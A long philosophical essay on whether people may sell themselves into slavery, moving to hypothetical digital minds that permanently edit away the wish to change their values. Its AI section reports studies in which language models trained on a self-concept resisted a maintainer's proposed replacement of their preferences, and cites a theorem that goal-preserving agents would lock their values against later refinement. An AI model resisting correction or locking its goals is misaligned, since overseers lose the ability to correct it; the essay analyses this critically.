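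## Selling oneself into slavery

The Giving What We Can pledge covers only part of a member's income, whereas a person who sold himself into slavery would give up all his future choices. Philosophers often test theories of freedom on a contract in which a sane adult sells himself as a slave for life, with no right to leave and no limit on what the buyer may order. Anyone who rejects this contract has to deny that competent adults may always bind themselves permanently, and has to explain what makes it worse than a vow.

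### Mill's argument

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. Someone who sells himself into slavery seems to harm only himself, so this principle appears to permit the sale. Mill nevertheless agreed that such a contract should be void, as it was in Britain and most other countries he considered civilised.

Mill argued that we normally leave people's voluntary choices alone because doing so serves their liberty. A man's choice is evidence that what he chooses is "desirable, or at the least endurable, to him", and he will usually do better by pursuing his own good in his own way. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up every later use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Remaining a slave is then no evidence that the life suits him, because he cannot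 leave. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free".

This passage contains two arguments, and the one about evidence is better. A farmhand who could quit any Friday but returns every Monday keeps giving new evidence that he can bear the job. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives such evidence only once, on the day of the sale, when he knows least about the life he is choosing.

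The philosopher Joel Feinberg rebuts the other argument, that freedom cannot include the freedom to end itself, in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983). He distinguishes the number of options a person has from the person's right to decide what to do with them. Suppose Canada's parliament voted unanimously to join the United States, and other countries stopped it with threats. Canada would still be independent, but it could fairly complain that they had violated its right to decide. A person can use a right to give up that same right without contradiction, though doing so may be very unwise.

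### Whether the argument proves too much

Mill recognised that his reasons applied well beyond slavery. He thought people who had bound themselves to each other should be able to release each other, and that perhaps only contracts about money should be impossible to back out of. He cited Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wanted the law to limit the length of any contract for personal service and to let either spouse end a marriage by saying so.

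Mill found this too simple, because a husband may have encouraged his wife to build her life around his promise, and they may have children. He thought the husband's obligations to them should make little difference to his legal freedom to leave, but a great difference to whether he ought to leave. Mill's argument therefore counts against marriages that the law will not dissolve. It mostly does not apply to religious vows, since a modern state will not force a nun to return to her convent.

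*What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* (Sneddon, 2001) discusses Richard Doerflinger's use of the ban on self-sale to argue against assisted suicide. Doerflinger reasoned that death ends all freedom, whereas a slave keeps a little, so a society that forbids voluntary slavery for freedom's sake should not help people to die. This would follow if the aim were to preserve as much freedom as possible. It does not follow from Mill's argument about evidence, because that argument concerns people stuck in a life they may find unendurable, and a dead person isn't stuck in any life. There may be other good reasons to restrict assisted suicide, such as doubt about whether a patient's wish is settled.

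Gerald Dworkin, who lists slavery contracts among his examples in *Paternalism*, agreed with Mill about them. Sneddon explains that Dworkin drew from Mill the principle that we may override someone's choice for his own good only to preserve a wider range of freedom for him. Dworkin thought this would also justify laws on seat belts and motorcycle helmets. But a woman who enters an enclosed convent also has fewer options afterwards, and so does a couple with six children. Feinberg imagines people dragging a man, kicking, out of a police state and into a democracy. He has many more options there, but they have still taken a decision about his life away from him. If the slavery contract is wrong, it can't be simply because it leaves a person with fewer options.

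### Nozick's free person

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick took the opposite view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he wrote that he believed a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. LibreTexts' *Anarchy State and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* describes this as his most controversial claim. Nozick thought that nobody may violate a person's rights, even for a good cause, but that people can give up their own rights.

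The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) argues that critics have misread a passage in which people sell shares in their rights until others hold a majority and can control them. It says the passage is an allegory about the growth of the state, and that slavery would be incompatible with inviolable rights. It is right about the allegory, but Nozick directly answers whether people may sell themselves into slavery elsewhere in his own book. His position is also coherent, because a person can waive a right that others may not violate. A boxer, for example, has a right not to be hit and waives it when he steps into the ring.

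Nozick's view has the advantage of consistency. We let adults give away all their money and risk their lives climbing mountains, so it is reasonable to ask why they should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery. He added that a free system would also let people permanently commit never to do so. Someone who feared one day becoming desperate enough to sell himself would have a good reason to make that commitment.

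David Ellerman tried to show that liberals had no good reply. In 1982 he published an ironic article under the name J. Philmore, pretending to agree with Nozick. *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)* explains that he wanted to show that the usual arguments against selling oneself are superficial when they come from people who see nothing wrong with renting oneself out as an employee. If a man may sell his working hours one week at a time until he is seventy, it isn't obvious why he may not sell them all at once.

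Ellerman himself argues that nobody can really hand over his agency. A slave whose master orders him to commit a robbery still has to decide whether to obey, and a court would hold him responsible. Feinberg agrees that a slave who kills on his master's orders remains accountable, because the victim's right not to be killed was never the slave's to give away. This shows that a buyer cannot turn a person into a mere tool, but it doesn't rule out a lifelong duty to obey the master's every lawful order, which would still be bad.

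### Feinberg on consent and enforcement

Feinberg's position falls between Mill's and Nozick's. He accepts that a person is entitled to choose to become a slave, however foolish the choice, if it is fully voluntary. But he doubts that many such choices would be fully voluntary, and he thinks the state has good reasons not to enforce even those that are.

Some people might want slavery for its own sake, perhaps to atone for a sin or learn humility. Feinberg thinks officials should check such motives carefully, but he does not assume they are all signs of illness, since hermits have chosen comparable hardships. These people hardly need a contract, because they can obey someone every day without one.

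Others might sell themselves for money. Feinberg imagines a man who becomes a slave in return for ten million dollars for a sick widow's children or for medical research. The buyer would have to pay in advance, and pay someone else, because a slave with no rights could never collect a debt from his master. Here a contract would serve a purpose, but only if the slave changed his mind and ran away. The state would then have to hunt him down, return him in irons and prosecute anyone who hid him. Feinberg argues that this would seriously harm other people, so the state can refuse to take part without claiming to know what is good for the slave. Its refusal also punishes nobody, since the man can still go to the buyer's house and do as he is told.

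It would be hard to find out whether a seller had really consented. Feinberg's rule in *Legal Paternalism* (1971) is that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is (quoted in Arneson, *Mill versus Paternalism*, 1980). He suggested that the evidence about slavery contracts would be so poor, and a mistake so serious, that the state might presume in every case that the consent was not voluntary.

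An example from Virginia supports his caution. In 1856 the state passed a law that let free Black people choose a master and become slaves, and some applied. The state also required people whose owners had freed them to leave within a year, which could mean leaving a husband, wife or children who were still enslaved. An official who asked only whether anyone had forced the applicants to sign would not have learned that this requirement had led them to apply.

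The weakness of Feinberg's presumption is that better evidence could overturn it. Suppose a seller had a comfortable life, passed every psychiatric test and repeated his request each year for ten years. Feinberg would still have the objection about manhunts, but he could no longer say that the man had not chosen voluntarily. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, also by Arneson, rejects Feinberg's starting point and argues that preventing harm to a person can sometimes justify overriding even his fully voluntary choice. Anyone who rejects that view but still objects to the sale needs to find something wrong with the arrangement itself.

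### What courts will enforce

The Thirteenth Amendment to the American constitution has banned slavery and involuntary servitude since 1865, except as punishment for a crime. In 1867 Congress banned peonage, in which a creditor forces someone to work off a debt, even if the debtor originally agreed to it. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the Supreme Court explained that a man may agree to pay a debt with his labour, and his creditor may sue him for damages if he stops working, but nobody may force him to continue. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit.

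Courts treat ordinary jobs the same way. If a singer walks out on a three-year contract, a court may order her to pay for the loss she caused, but it will not order her to sing. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court went a little further and stopped a singer from performing at a rival theatre. American courts are wary of even that sort of pressure. Aditi Bagchi's *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* notes that they will not enforce a promise not to work for an employer's competitors if its terms are too broad. The singer's employer must also limit its losses, so it can't leave her role unfilled for three years and charge her for the whole loss.

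Military service is the main exception. An enlisted volunteer must obey a wide range of orders and can go to prison for deserting. But he signs up for a fixed term, the army can't sell him, and he may refuse an order to commit a crime.

### The power to revise commitments

The law lets people make contracts for personal service but won't make them perform. Bagchi argues that this apparent oddity is a strength. We keep thinking after we make a promise, and acting on our new conclusions is as much a way of shaping our lives as promising is. Someone who could never revise her values would only be carrying out instructions from an earlier version of herself.

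The legal philosopher Dori Kimel offered a milder defence of promising, arguing that people can protect themselves by promising only to try, and that their friends ought to release them from promises that become too burdensome. Bagchi replies that this helps when circumstances change, but not when the person changes. A promise to collect a friend from the airport "unless I come to decide that you are not worth the trouble" is hardly a promise. Bagchi still thinks promises can bind, and that people who dislike being tied down can make fewer of them. But because nobody can easily live without contracts, Bagchi thinks contract law should leave room for people who change their minds.

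Matsumura argues against giving the later decision priority. The earlier choice may have been just as central to the person's life, and setting it aside disappoints whoever relied on it. Doing so can also prevent other people from making similar plans, because nobody will rely on a promise that courts won't enforce. This objection is strong when damages can't make up for the other person's loss, but a slave's buyer has mostly lost money, which damages can repay.

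The slavery contract is also bad for someone who cares only about the power to make commitments, because signing it destroys that power. A person who backs out of one contract can still sign another, but a slave with no rights cannot make a binding promise to a wife or an employer, or even pledge a tenth of his income to charity.

### Scope, control and release

A nun in perpetual vows gives up a great deal, but her superiors must follow canon law and she can petition to leave. A slave's contract, by contrast, covers everything he does, and his buyer profits from working him harder. The buyer could release him, but has paid a large sum for the right to keep him.

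People accept each of these conditions separately. A devoted disciple may do whatever his teacher asks, but he can leave when the teacher asks too much. A soldier can't leave, but he knows when his service will end. A donor can't take back an irrevocable gift, but the recipient gains no power over anything else the donor does.

The conditions are much worse together because each removes a protection that would make the others bearable. Since the slave's duties have no limit, he cannot know what he is agreeing to. Lucy, the microbiologist with schizophrenia, could write a sensible directive because she had taken the medicine before, but nobody can try every order a master might give over forty years before agreeing to obey them. The slave's mistake would matter less if the master had no reason to exploit it, or if the slave could leave once he realized he had made it.

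The parties could make the contract less objectionable by limiting the hours, forbidding beatings and freeing the slave after seven years. It would then resemble the indentured servitude that brought many poor Europeans to colonial America. American law now forbids that too, because a master who can force a servant to stay for seven years has a great deal of power over him. If the servant could quit and pay damages, the arrangement would be ordinary employment.

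### The contented slave

Suppose a man sells himself to a kind master and is happy for the rest of his life. The objection about lost choice looks much weaker in hindsight because he never misses the choices he gave up, but his happiness does not justify the contract. Feinberg points out that a man who never changes his mind could have stayed without an irrevocable contract. The contract would have made a difference only if he had become unhappy. His contentment would be even weaker evidence if his training as a slave had produced it.

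The slave also remains in his master's power. The master could sell him tomorrow or start beating him, and he would have no right to object. In Nozick's *The Tale of the Slave* (1974), a brutal master becomes kinder step by step. First he limits beatings to violations of stated rules, and then he divides things among all his slaves according to need and merit. By the end, the slave has one vote among ten thousand people who jointly decide what everyone must do. Nozick asks at which step the story stopped being about a slave. He meant to make readers uneasy about majority rule, but the early steps also show that a master can become much kinder without giving up any of his power.

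Philosophers in the republican tradition call this power domination. On their view, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with him at will, even if the other person never does. It is harder for Mill to object to slavery on this ground, because he thought of liberty mainly as the absence of interference, as Lovett explains in *Mill on consensual domination*. On Mill's view, a slave whose master never interferes would seem to be free.

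Sneddon also thinks the wrong lies in the slave's status. He points out that freeing a dying slave shows him real respect, even though he has no time left to use his freedom. Lost options can't explain that. Sneddon argues that people have a right to rule their own lives because they can reflect on how to live, and that signing a contract can't remove this right because it doesn't remove that ability. This conclusion needs more support, since people often waive rights without losing the abilities behind them. A patient who consents to surgery is as capable of running her life as she was before. But she consents to one operation and can change her mind until it starts, so her waiver doesn't show that anyone could give up the whole right for good.

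A person can also lose nearly all his choices without having a master. A man who sails alone to a remote island and burns his boat may have even fewer options than the contented slave, but no one has power over him. Most people would try to talk him out of it and then let him go, which suggests that domination is much of what is wrong with the slavery contract. Mill's worry about evidence still applies to him, because he committed himself for life based on what he knew before he left. But if he made a mistake, he can at least regret it.

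## A digital mind that removes its own wish to change back

A digital mind that makes an irreversible choice might also be able to delete any regret about it, whereas a man who burns his boats on a remote island can still regret doing so. The digital mind might be, for example, Nadia, a hypothetical emulation of a human botanist who has agreed to look after a seed bank for the next five hundred years. She thinks the work matters, but she loves music more, and she expects to want to leave after a few decades. Instead of only promising to stay, as a human would have to, she could edit her motives so that she never wanted to leave.

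### How the edit works

She would start with the motive that worries her, making herself care more about the seeds and less about music while leaving her memory and skills alone. If she stopped there, she might remember how much a quartet used to move her and ask for the feeling back.

To prevent this, she would also have to remove her wish to revert, which is probably not a single wish. She might want her old motives back because of what is left of her love of music, loyalty to the friends she used to play with, or a general habit of asking whether her life suits her. She would have to weaken all of these, so making the edit permanent might change her more than the edit itself did. Or she could leave them alone and add a self-protective motive strong enough to outweigh them, such as a wish to remain someone who puts the seeds first.

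She might then get rid of her means of reverting by deleting the saved state from before the edit or giving up access to her own code.

A mind with simpler motives could skip the middle step. If Nadia came to care only about the seeds, she would judge any proposal to restore her love of music by its effect on the seeds, and turn it down. Perrier (2026) proves in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that when a system changes the machinery it uses to evaluate and recognise itself, it will generally disturb its picture of itself too, if that picture is built from the same machinery. The proof is very abstract and describes no existing system, but Nadia's case is a plain example, because her love of music is both what she changes and part of what she would use to judge the change.

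The edit is a trial if it leaves Nadia with both the wish and the means to change back. She can work at the seed bank for a year and change back if she dislikes it, like a husband who stops taking a daily pill to see how he feels without it.

If she still wishes to change back but no longer can, she is like a patient who regrets brain surgery. She may be miserable for centuries, but she knows that something is wrong and can say so. Other people can look for a way to help her, and anyone considering the same edit can learn from her.

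If she keeps the means to change back but loses the wish to, she may leave her saved state in storage for five hundred years and never run it. Others could restore her, but they would be overriding a mind that may be competent. *Saving Machines From Themselves* (Suber, 2002) compares this to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim, on the grounds that their Methodist self would never have agreed to convert.

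If she loses both, nobody can help her even if everyone else is sure that she made a mistake.

Losing only the means to change back is the most distressing of these for Nadia, since she would know about a mistake she could not correct. But a mistake is harder to discover if she loses the wish to change back, because she is the person best placed to notice it and would no longer be looking for it.

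### What AI systems can change in themselves now

AI systems can already edit themselves to a limited extent. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a language model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The model could write code to change the weights and test the changed version on practice problems, but it could not use ordinary training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. In five of the eight sessions that Fan and colleagues report in most detail, it withdrew its edit after testing. Smaller models in the same family did worse. One with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy fell from 47.5 per cent to zero.

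This edit changed an ability, and the researchers could check it against problems with known answers. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a system in which each edited model writes the next edit. Because repeated self-training can drift, the system accepts an edit only if the edited model passes a fixed external check on problems the editing model never sees. There is no known answer to check against for whether Nadia should love music.

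AI systems that revise their values have mostly revised written descriptions of them. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and decide when to stop. Two Claude models declared that they had finished in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o did so in one of its nine runs, and another of its runs reached 101 versions without stopping. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts, but Stroganov did not measure how the models behaved. *MicroVerse* (2026), which tracks simulated agents as they rewrite their own values and moral boundaries, likewise warns that an agent's self-description can change without its values changing.

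Behaviour can also stay changed after the description goes back to normal. In a test reported in Tallam's *Layered Mutability* (2026), an AI agent worked under instructions to be brisk and decisive, and built up memories of users who rewarded this. Tallam then restored its original, more cautious instructions but left the memories. On a scale where the cautious agent had scored 2 for decisiveness and the brisk one 7, the restored agent scored 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained. The test used only one model and five tasks, but it shows how someone could lose the means of reverting without noticing. If Nadia recorded the motive she had edited but not everything that later developed around it, restoring that motive might not return her to how she was before.

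*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on self-protective motives. Five models were trained to describe themselves as *being* their preferences, so that a change of preferences would produce a different individual. The training examples contained nothing about wanting to survive or resisting change. When a maintainer in an imagined scenario proposed to replace their preferences, these models refused more often than the untrained versions, by 24 percentage points. They also agreed to let an identical copy take over from them 84 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the untrained versions. They seem to have been protecting their preferences rather than the running program. The results suggest that a motive can become self-protective without anyone intending it, but they are multiple-choice answers about hypothetical events,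 so they do not show that a model would resist a real edit.

### Why a mind would normally keep its goals

If Nadia loves music, a future in which she neglects it should look bad to her now, so it is not obvious why any mind would make an edit like hers. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) states this argument formally as a theorem.

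In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it chooses what to do in the world and also what goal it will have next. A goal here is a rule that gives every outcome a score between 0 and 1. If the agent expects scores of s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, it values the future at

s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is a constant below 1 that works like Strotz's *k*. What the agent does depends on which goal it uses to work out the scores.

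Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that discovers a bug. By typing a certain command, it can replace its goal with one that scores every outcome as 1. Suppose that each step is a game, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the program wins 60 per cent of the time. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so it values carrying on at 0.6 × 10 = 6. After using the bug, it would have no reason to play well and might win 5 per cent of its games.

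A program that scores each future game by the goal it will have at that time gives the bug a score of 10, so it types the command. A program that scores every game by its current goal, and predicts that it will play badly after the edit, gives the bug only 0.5 and doesn't type the command. A program that fails to predict any change in its play scores the future at 6 either way, so it has no reason to avoid the edit and might wreck itself by accident.

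The theorem concerns the program that foresees the effects of its edits and judges them by its current goal. If such a program starts out choosing as well as possible, it will never make an edit that leads it to act worse by its original goal, though it can still make harmless edits, such as speeding up its code. This program is idealised, since it knows exactly what every edit would do, but the reasoning applies to anyone who cares about something and can predict what will happen if she stops caring about it.

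The same reasoning explains why Nadia would not change back. After the edit, she would judge by her new goals and conclude that the old Nadia would neglect something important.

A mind's wish to preserve its goals can give it a reason to lock its values, so that wish does not protect against irreversible edits. Everitt and colleagues point out that some designers want an AI to keep refining its goal as it learns more about what people want. If such an AI judges the future by its current goal, it will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning, because any later refinement would lead it to pursue something else.

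### Conflict, drift and assurance

The agent in the theorem has a single goal, whereas Nadia loves music but also wants to keep her promise about the seeds, and these desires conflict. Suber thinks self-editing would be most attractive in this situation. An alcoholic who wants to stop wanting alcohol has to struggle for years, but a digital mind that knew which lines of its code to change could remove an unwanted desire by reprogramming itself, which would take patience but no willpower.

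A digital drinker would still need to want the change more than it wanted the drink. Suber observes that the power to edit oneself favours the stronger desire, which need not be the one the mind endorses. If the drinker's craving were stronger than its shame, it might delete the shame. An edit can therefore end an inner conflict without settling it well, and if the edit is permanent, much depends on which desire happened to be stronger when the mind made it.

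Nadia may also expect her values to drift whatever she does. The theorem compares editing a goal with keeping it, but a mind that will live for centuries may not be able to keep its goals by leaving them alone. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that long coding sessions shifted the manner and self-description of most of the 23 AI models it tested, though the sessions were transcripts from other systems. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short written statements of values, such as openness to change or its opposite, conservation. Agents with the openness values performed best and those with the conservation values worst. When the agents could revise the statements, the distinctive effect of each set faded, as the best performers lost some of their advantage and the worst improved.

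Suber describes how deliberate edits could also lead to drift. A mind edits itself to satisfy one desire, and a side effect gives it a second. It edits itself again to satisfy the second and acquires a third, and so on. It agrees to every step, but it could become something it would have found appalling at the start.

Someone who fears that her values will drift has a reason to lock them while she still likes them. But drift can be hard to distinguish from learning. In another of Suber's examples, a mind sets out to find the secret of joy and ends up deciding, as some Greek sages did, that tranquillity is better. It has lost its original goal, but most of us would say it has learned something. If Nadia locks her values against drift, she also locks them against this kind of learning, as Parfit's nobleman tried to do.

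She might also make the edit to reassure someone else. The seed bank's owners cannot know whether she will keep a promise for five hundred years. If they could read her code and see that she had no wish to leave, they might trust her with the job and pay well for the assurance, perhaps by funding three orchestras for as long as she stays edited. Given her present love of music, that could be a good bargain, because the world would have more music even though she had stopped caring about it.

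Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this bargain, because it assumes that the world responds only to what an agent does, not to the edits it makes to itself. If other people can see and reward an edit, a mind that judges everything by its current goals may choose to give those goals up. The owners would also want her wish to revert removed. Otherwise, she could take the job, wait for the orchestras to hire their players, and change back.

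### Benefits that do not need permanence

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that editing motives could bring great benefits. It could protect people's higher ideals from momentary temptation, helping them break addictions or stick to long-term investments. It could make promises more stable. It could also help people become more virtuous, enjoy life more and cope better with adversity.

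Most of these benefits do not depend on removing the wish to change back. An unwilling addict who deletes his craving is unlikely to want it back, and if he does, he has probably found a drawback he should take seriously. A person who has made herself more cheerful can presumably stay cheerful while still being able to question whether the change was a good idea.

Permanence serves a purpose when the earlier self wants protection against a considered change of mind, or when somebody else needs to be sure that the later self will not change its mind. Parfit's nobleman had the first reason for permanence, and Nadia partly has both. Removing the wish to revert is also hardest to justify in these cases, because the later self might have had good reasons to change back.

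Bostrom and Shulman describe how the edit could go wrong. Someone who knows too little fails to foresee a practical or philosophical drawback, and afterwards she doesn't want to undo the change because her new motives lead her to preserve them. An ordinary mistake thus becomes permanent even though nobody has tried to trap her. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, particularly "changes that could mistakenly eliminate the will to reverse them".

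Mistakes of this kind seem likely early on. Suber expects digital minds to be able to make precise changes to their code long before they understand what the changes will do. A mind could probably work out how to enlarge its memory, but finding the changes that would make its jokes funnier would take a lot of trial and error. One of his imagined machines tries to cure its migraines but ends up bringing them on deliberately, although they hurt as much as ever. This machine can still complain because it is in pain, but if the edit had also made it enjoy the pain, it would have reported a success.

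### Pressure to prove loyalty

So far Nadia has made up her own mind, but Bostrom and Shulman expect many people to face pressure from employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends or family. Governments might force citizens to become loyal, and criminals might do the same to their victims.

An employer wouldn't need to force anyone to delete the wish to resign. An applicant who has deleted it is safer to train than one who hasn't. Bostrom and Shulman add that an unusually compliant digital mind, unlike a human, can copy itself to meet the demand. A company could then fill ten thousand posts with copies of a single worker who had agreed to the edit, and everyone else would have to compete with her. Her consent might be entirely genuine and still leave the others with little choice.

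In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that a religious zealot might choose to be so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind. A political extremist might adopt an irrevocable preference for his party to show the depth of his loyalty. MacAskill doesn't think only extremists would do this. A community might strongly pressure its members to feel an unshakeable horror of views it finds unacceptable, such as racism or communism.

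The extremist's edit is partly a signal, and its permanence makes it convincing. Party members who still have doubts can profess loyalty, but they cannot prove it in the same way. Once a few members have made the edit, the rest start to look half-hearted. Covenant marriage put similar but milder pressure on reluctant partners, who could still get divorced.

Bostrom and Shulman worry that pressure of this kind could produce spirals of commitment to narrow causes. Each faction would have less reason to argue with its opponents, knowing that nothing could persuade them. The pressure would also be greatest during a bitter conflict, when people are least likely to judge well what they should believe forever.

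Death has so far limited how long any one person's convictions could last. MacAskill points out that digital minds need not die, and that some might hold power for a very long time. A zealot who makes his own beliefs permanent may harm mainly himself, but if he governs a country, he also settles many matters for everyone else. That would give other people a reason to restrict such edits, even if he would have every right to make them were he the only one affected.

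### "I can do no other"

Permanence looks less like a trap if being unable to want anything else can be part of who a person is. Harry Frankfurt argued for this in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982). His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly told the assembly at Worms in 1521, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Luther was physically able to recant, but he could not bring himself to do it and did not want to be able to. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. He thought it makes a person freer, because the limit comes from what he himself cares about. Someone who could bring himself to do anything would have no settled character for his choices to express.

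A defender of Nadia's edit could say that she is giving herself the kind of inability Luther had. After the edit, she cannot bring herself to abandon the seeds, and she is glad of it. The defender could argue that this inability expresses her nature, just as Luther's expressed his.

The usual reply is that her necessity came about in the wrong way. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two academics, Ann, who has become devoted to her work over many years, and Beth, who is more easy-going until her dean has her secretly brainwashed into having exactly Ann's values. Both women now endorse their devotion equally, yet most people would say that only Ann's is her own. The example is convincing, but Nadia, unlike Beth, agreed to the change. Suber treats this as the crucial difference. If someone makes you vile and makes you like it, you approve only afterwards, whereas a mind that edits itself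 approves beforehand. He allows that even prior approval may not count if it comes from a desire that an earlier, bungled edit produced.

Values that no one has edited can also come from accidents. Luther became a monk because he had vowed to do so when a thunderstorm frightened him. It would be strange to count a conviction as someone's own if it began with a fright in a storm, but not if she chose it after ten years' thought. The history objection is therefore strong against edits that others impose but rather weak against edits that someone carefully chooses for herself.

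Luther's life suggests a better objection. He took perpetual vows as a young man and kept them for years, but by 1521 he had come to think such vows were a mistake, and he later married a former nun. If he had deleted any wish to leave when he entered the monastery, he might never have taken his stand at Worms. The necessity that Frankfurt admired developed while Luther was still able to change his mind.

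Threats could not move Luther, but he also told the assembly that he would recant if Scripture or clear reason convinced him that he was wrong. Nadia could similarly make herself immune to boredom but still able to notice if the seeds died or if another botanist needed the job more. MacAskill's zealot has given up this openness, since no evidence could ever change his mind.

In another of Frankfurt's examples, a mother decides that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the time comes she finds that she can't do it. She learns something about what she cares about because she can't carry out her decision. If she had been able to edit herself, she could have removed her reluctance and signed the papers. Volitional necessity can correct a person's decisions in this way, and a permanent edit would have ensured that nothing corrected hers.

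### When permanence is worth the risk

A permanent edit could still be a reasonable gamble if later reviews were likely to do more harm than good. Whether they would can be put in terms of three probabilities:

- *q* is the chance that the edit is a mistake.
- *c* is the chance that a later review would catch the mistake and undo it.
- *f* is the chance that the review would wrongly undo a good edit.

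An edit counts here as a mistake if Nadia would have rejected it beforehand had she known how it would turn out. This definition uses her values from before the edit, whereas Franklin-Hall's principle would use the ones she has afterward. Suppose for now that keeping a bad edit and losing a good one are equally bad, each with a loss of 1.

If the edit is permanent, she loses only when it was a mistake, so her expected loss is *q*. If it is open to review, she loses when the review misses a mistake or undoes a good edit, so her expected loss is *q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*f*. Permanence is better when *q* is the smaller of these, which simplifies to

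(1 − *q*)*f* > *qc*

The left side is the chance that the review destroys something good, and the right side is the chance that it prevents something bad.

Suppose that Nadia is 90 per cent sure of her edit, so *q* is 0.1, and that a review would catch four mistakes in five, so *c* is 0.8. Making the edit permanent is then better only if *f* is more than 0.08 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.089. If the review undoes one good edit in twenty, her expected loss is 0.065 with the review and 0.1 without it, so she should keep the review. If it undoes one good edit in five, her expected loss with the review rises to 0.2, and she would do better to make the edit permanent.

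Permanence is therefore better in some cases, for example when reviewers are prejudiced against an unusual way of life. But the result depends heavily on *q*, and people tend to be overconfident when they estimate it. More than half of the savers who signed John's penalty contract defaulted on it. If Nadia's chance of a mistake were about as high, at one in two, permanence would be better only if the review undid more than 80 per cent of good edits.

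A longer life need not count against permanence, because a good edit would last longer as well as a bad one. If a year of a bad edit does as much harm as losing a year of a good one, then a life of *T* years multiplies both sides of the inequality by *T*, and the same side stays larger. With *f* at 0.05, the review is worth 0.035 of the stake, which is 1.4 good years over forty years and 140 over four thousand. Nadia's answer is therefore the same if she will live for millennia, though she has more reason to get it right.

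A longer life may change the probabilities, however, by leaving time for more reviews. If a single verdict against the edit ends it for good, each additional review raises the chance of losing a good edit. Suppose that errors in the reviews are independent and that *f* is 0.05 for each. Two reviews are still slightly better than permanence, but three are worse, because together they have a 14 per cent chance of undoing a good edit and by the third there are hardly any mistakes left to catch.

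The stakes are also unlikely to be equal. If *B* is the loss from keeping a bad edit and *G* the loss from undoing a good one, and *A* is the value of the assurance that permanence gives to others, then permanence wins when

(1 − *q*)*fG* + *A* > *qcB*

In the original example, if keeping a bad edit is ten times as bad as losing a good one, *f* would have to exceed 0.89 for permanence to be the better choice without relying on *A*. If losing a good edit is ten times as bad as keeping a bad one, *f* would have to exceed only 0.009. The first case seems more common, because a permanent bad edit can't be undone. If a review wrongly restores Nadia's old motives, by contrast, she can explain why she wanted the edit and make it again, so she may lose only a few months.

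Assurance can outweigh this. With equal stakes and *f* at 0.05, the assurance needs to be worth only 0.035 of what is at stake, and three orchestras might well be worth that to Nadia. If a bad edit is ten times as bad, the assurance needs to be worth 0.755. Only the extra assurance that permanence adds counts, so if the seed bank's owners would be nearly as happy with a fifty-year edit, most of the value of *A* is available without permanence.

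All these figures depend on the review having some chance of catching a mistake. If Nadia has removed her wish to change back and then reviews the edit herself, both *c* and *f* are close to zero, because she will approve it either way. She loses almost nothing by giving up such a review. For the review to be worth keeping, someone who does not share her new motive has to make at least part of the judgement.

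## Trial copies, expiry dates and release held by others

A digital mind can have a version of itself without the new motive judge the change, which a person who takes a vow or has brain surgery cannot do. Nadia could edit a copy of herself and watch how it gets on at the seed bank for a year before deciding whether to make the same edit to herself. Or she could edit herself and leave a saved state from before the edit to judge the results later.

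### Choices that change the chooser

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines someone who has one chance to become a vampire. Her friends, who are already vampires, say they love it and would never go back, but that she will have to become one to understand why. Paul argues that she cannot choose by comparing what the two lives would be like, because she can't know what a vampire's life is like until she has one. Her friends' enthusiasm is also suspect, since their preferences are now vampires' preferences. Paul thinks some ordinary decisions, such as whether to have a first child, have the same structure. Someone facing such a decision may have to ask instead whether she wants to discover who she will become.

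*Opting* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1985) describes "big" decisions, which transform a person's beliefs and desires and cannot be undone. The person has to choose by her present beliefs and desires, then live by new ones that she cannot foresee. Ullmann-Margalit adds that the rejected option keeps a "shadow presence". For example, a physicist who could have been a concert pianist may go on measuring her life against the one she turned down. Nadia's edit is a big decision without this shadow presence, because she would no longer care about the life she had given up.

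Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little we can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. Someone who has helped bring up a much younger brother knows a good deal about being a parent. If everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, looking is reasonable even though nobody can say what the experience is like. Sarah Moss partly defends Paul by pointing out that such statistics may not apply to the person choosing. Even if half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a particular woman may belong to a group for whom that is rare.

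A trial copy would solve Moss's problem better than any survey, because it starts with exactly Nadia's memories and character. If it neglects its friends after the edit, she probably would too. But a one-year trial would give her little evidence about her three-hundredth year. She could run the copy a hundred times faster, so that it lived through a century in a year, but the seeds would not germinate any faster and her friends would seem almost frozen to the copy. She would learn how it copes with a century of near-solitude rather than with the life she is considering.

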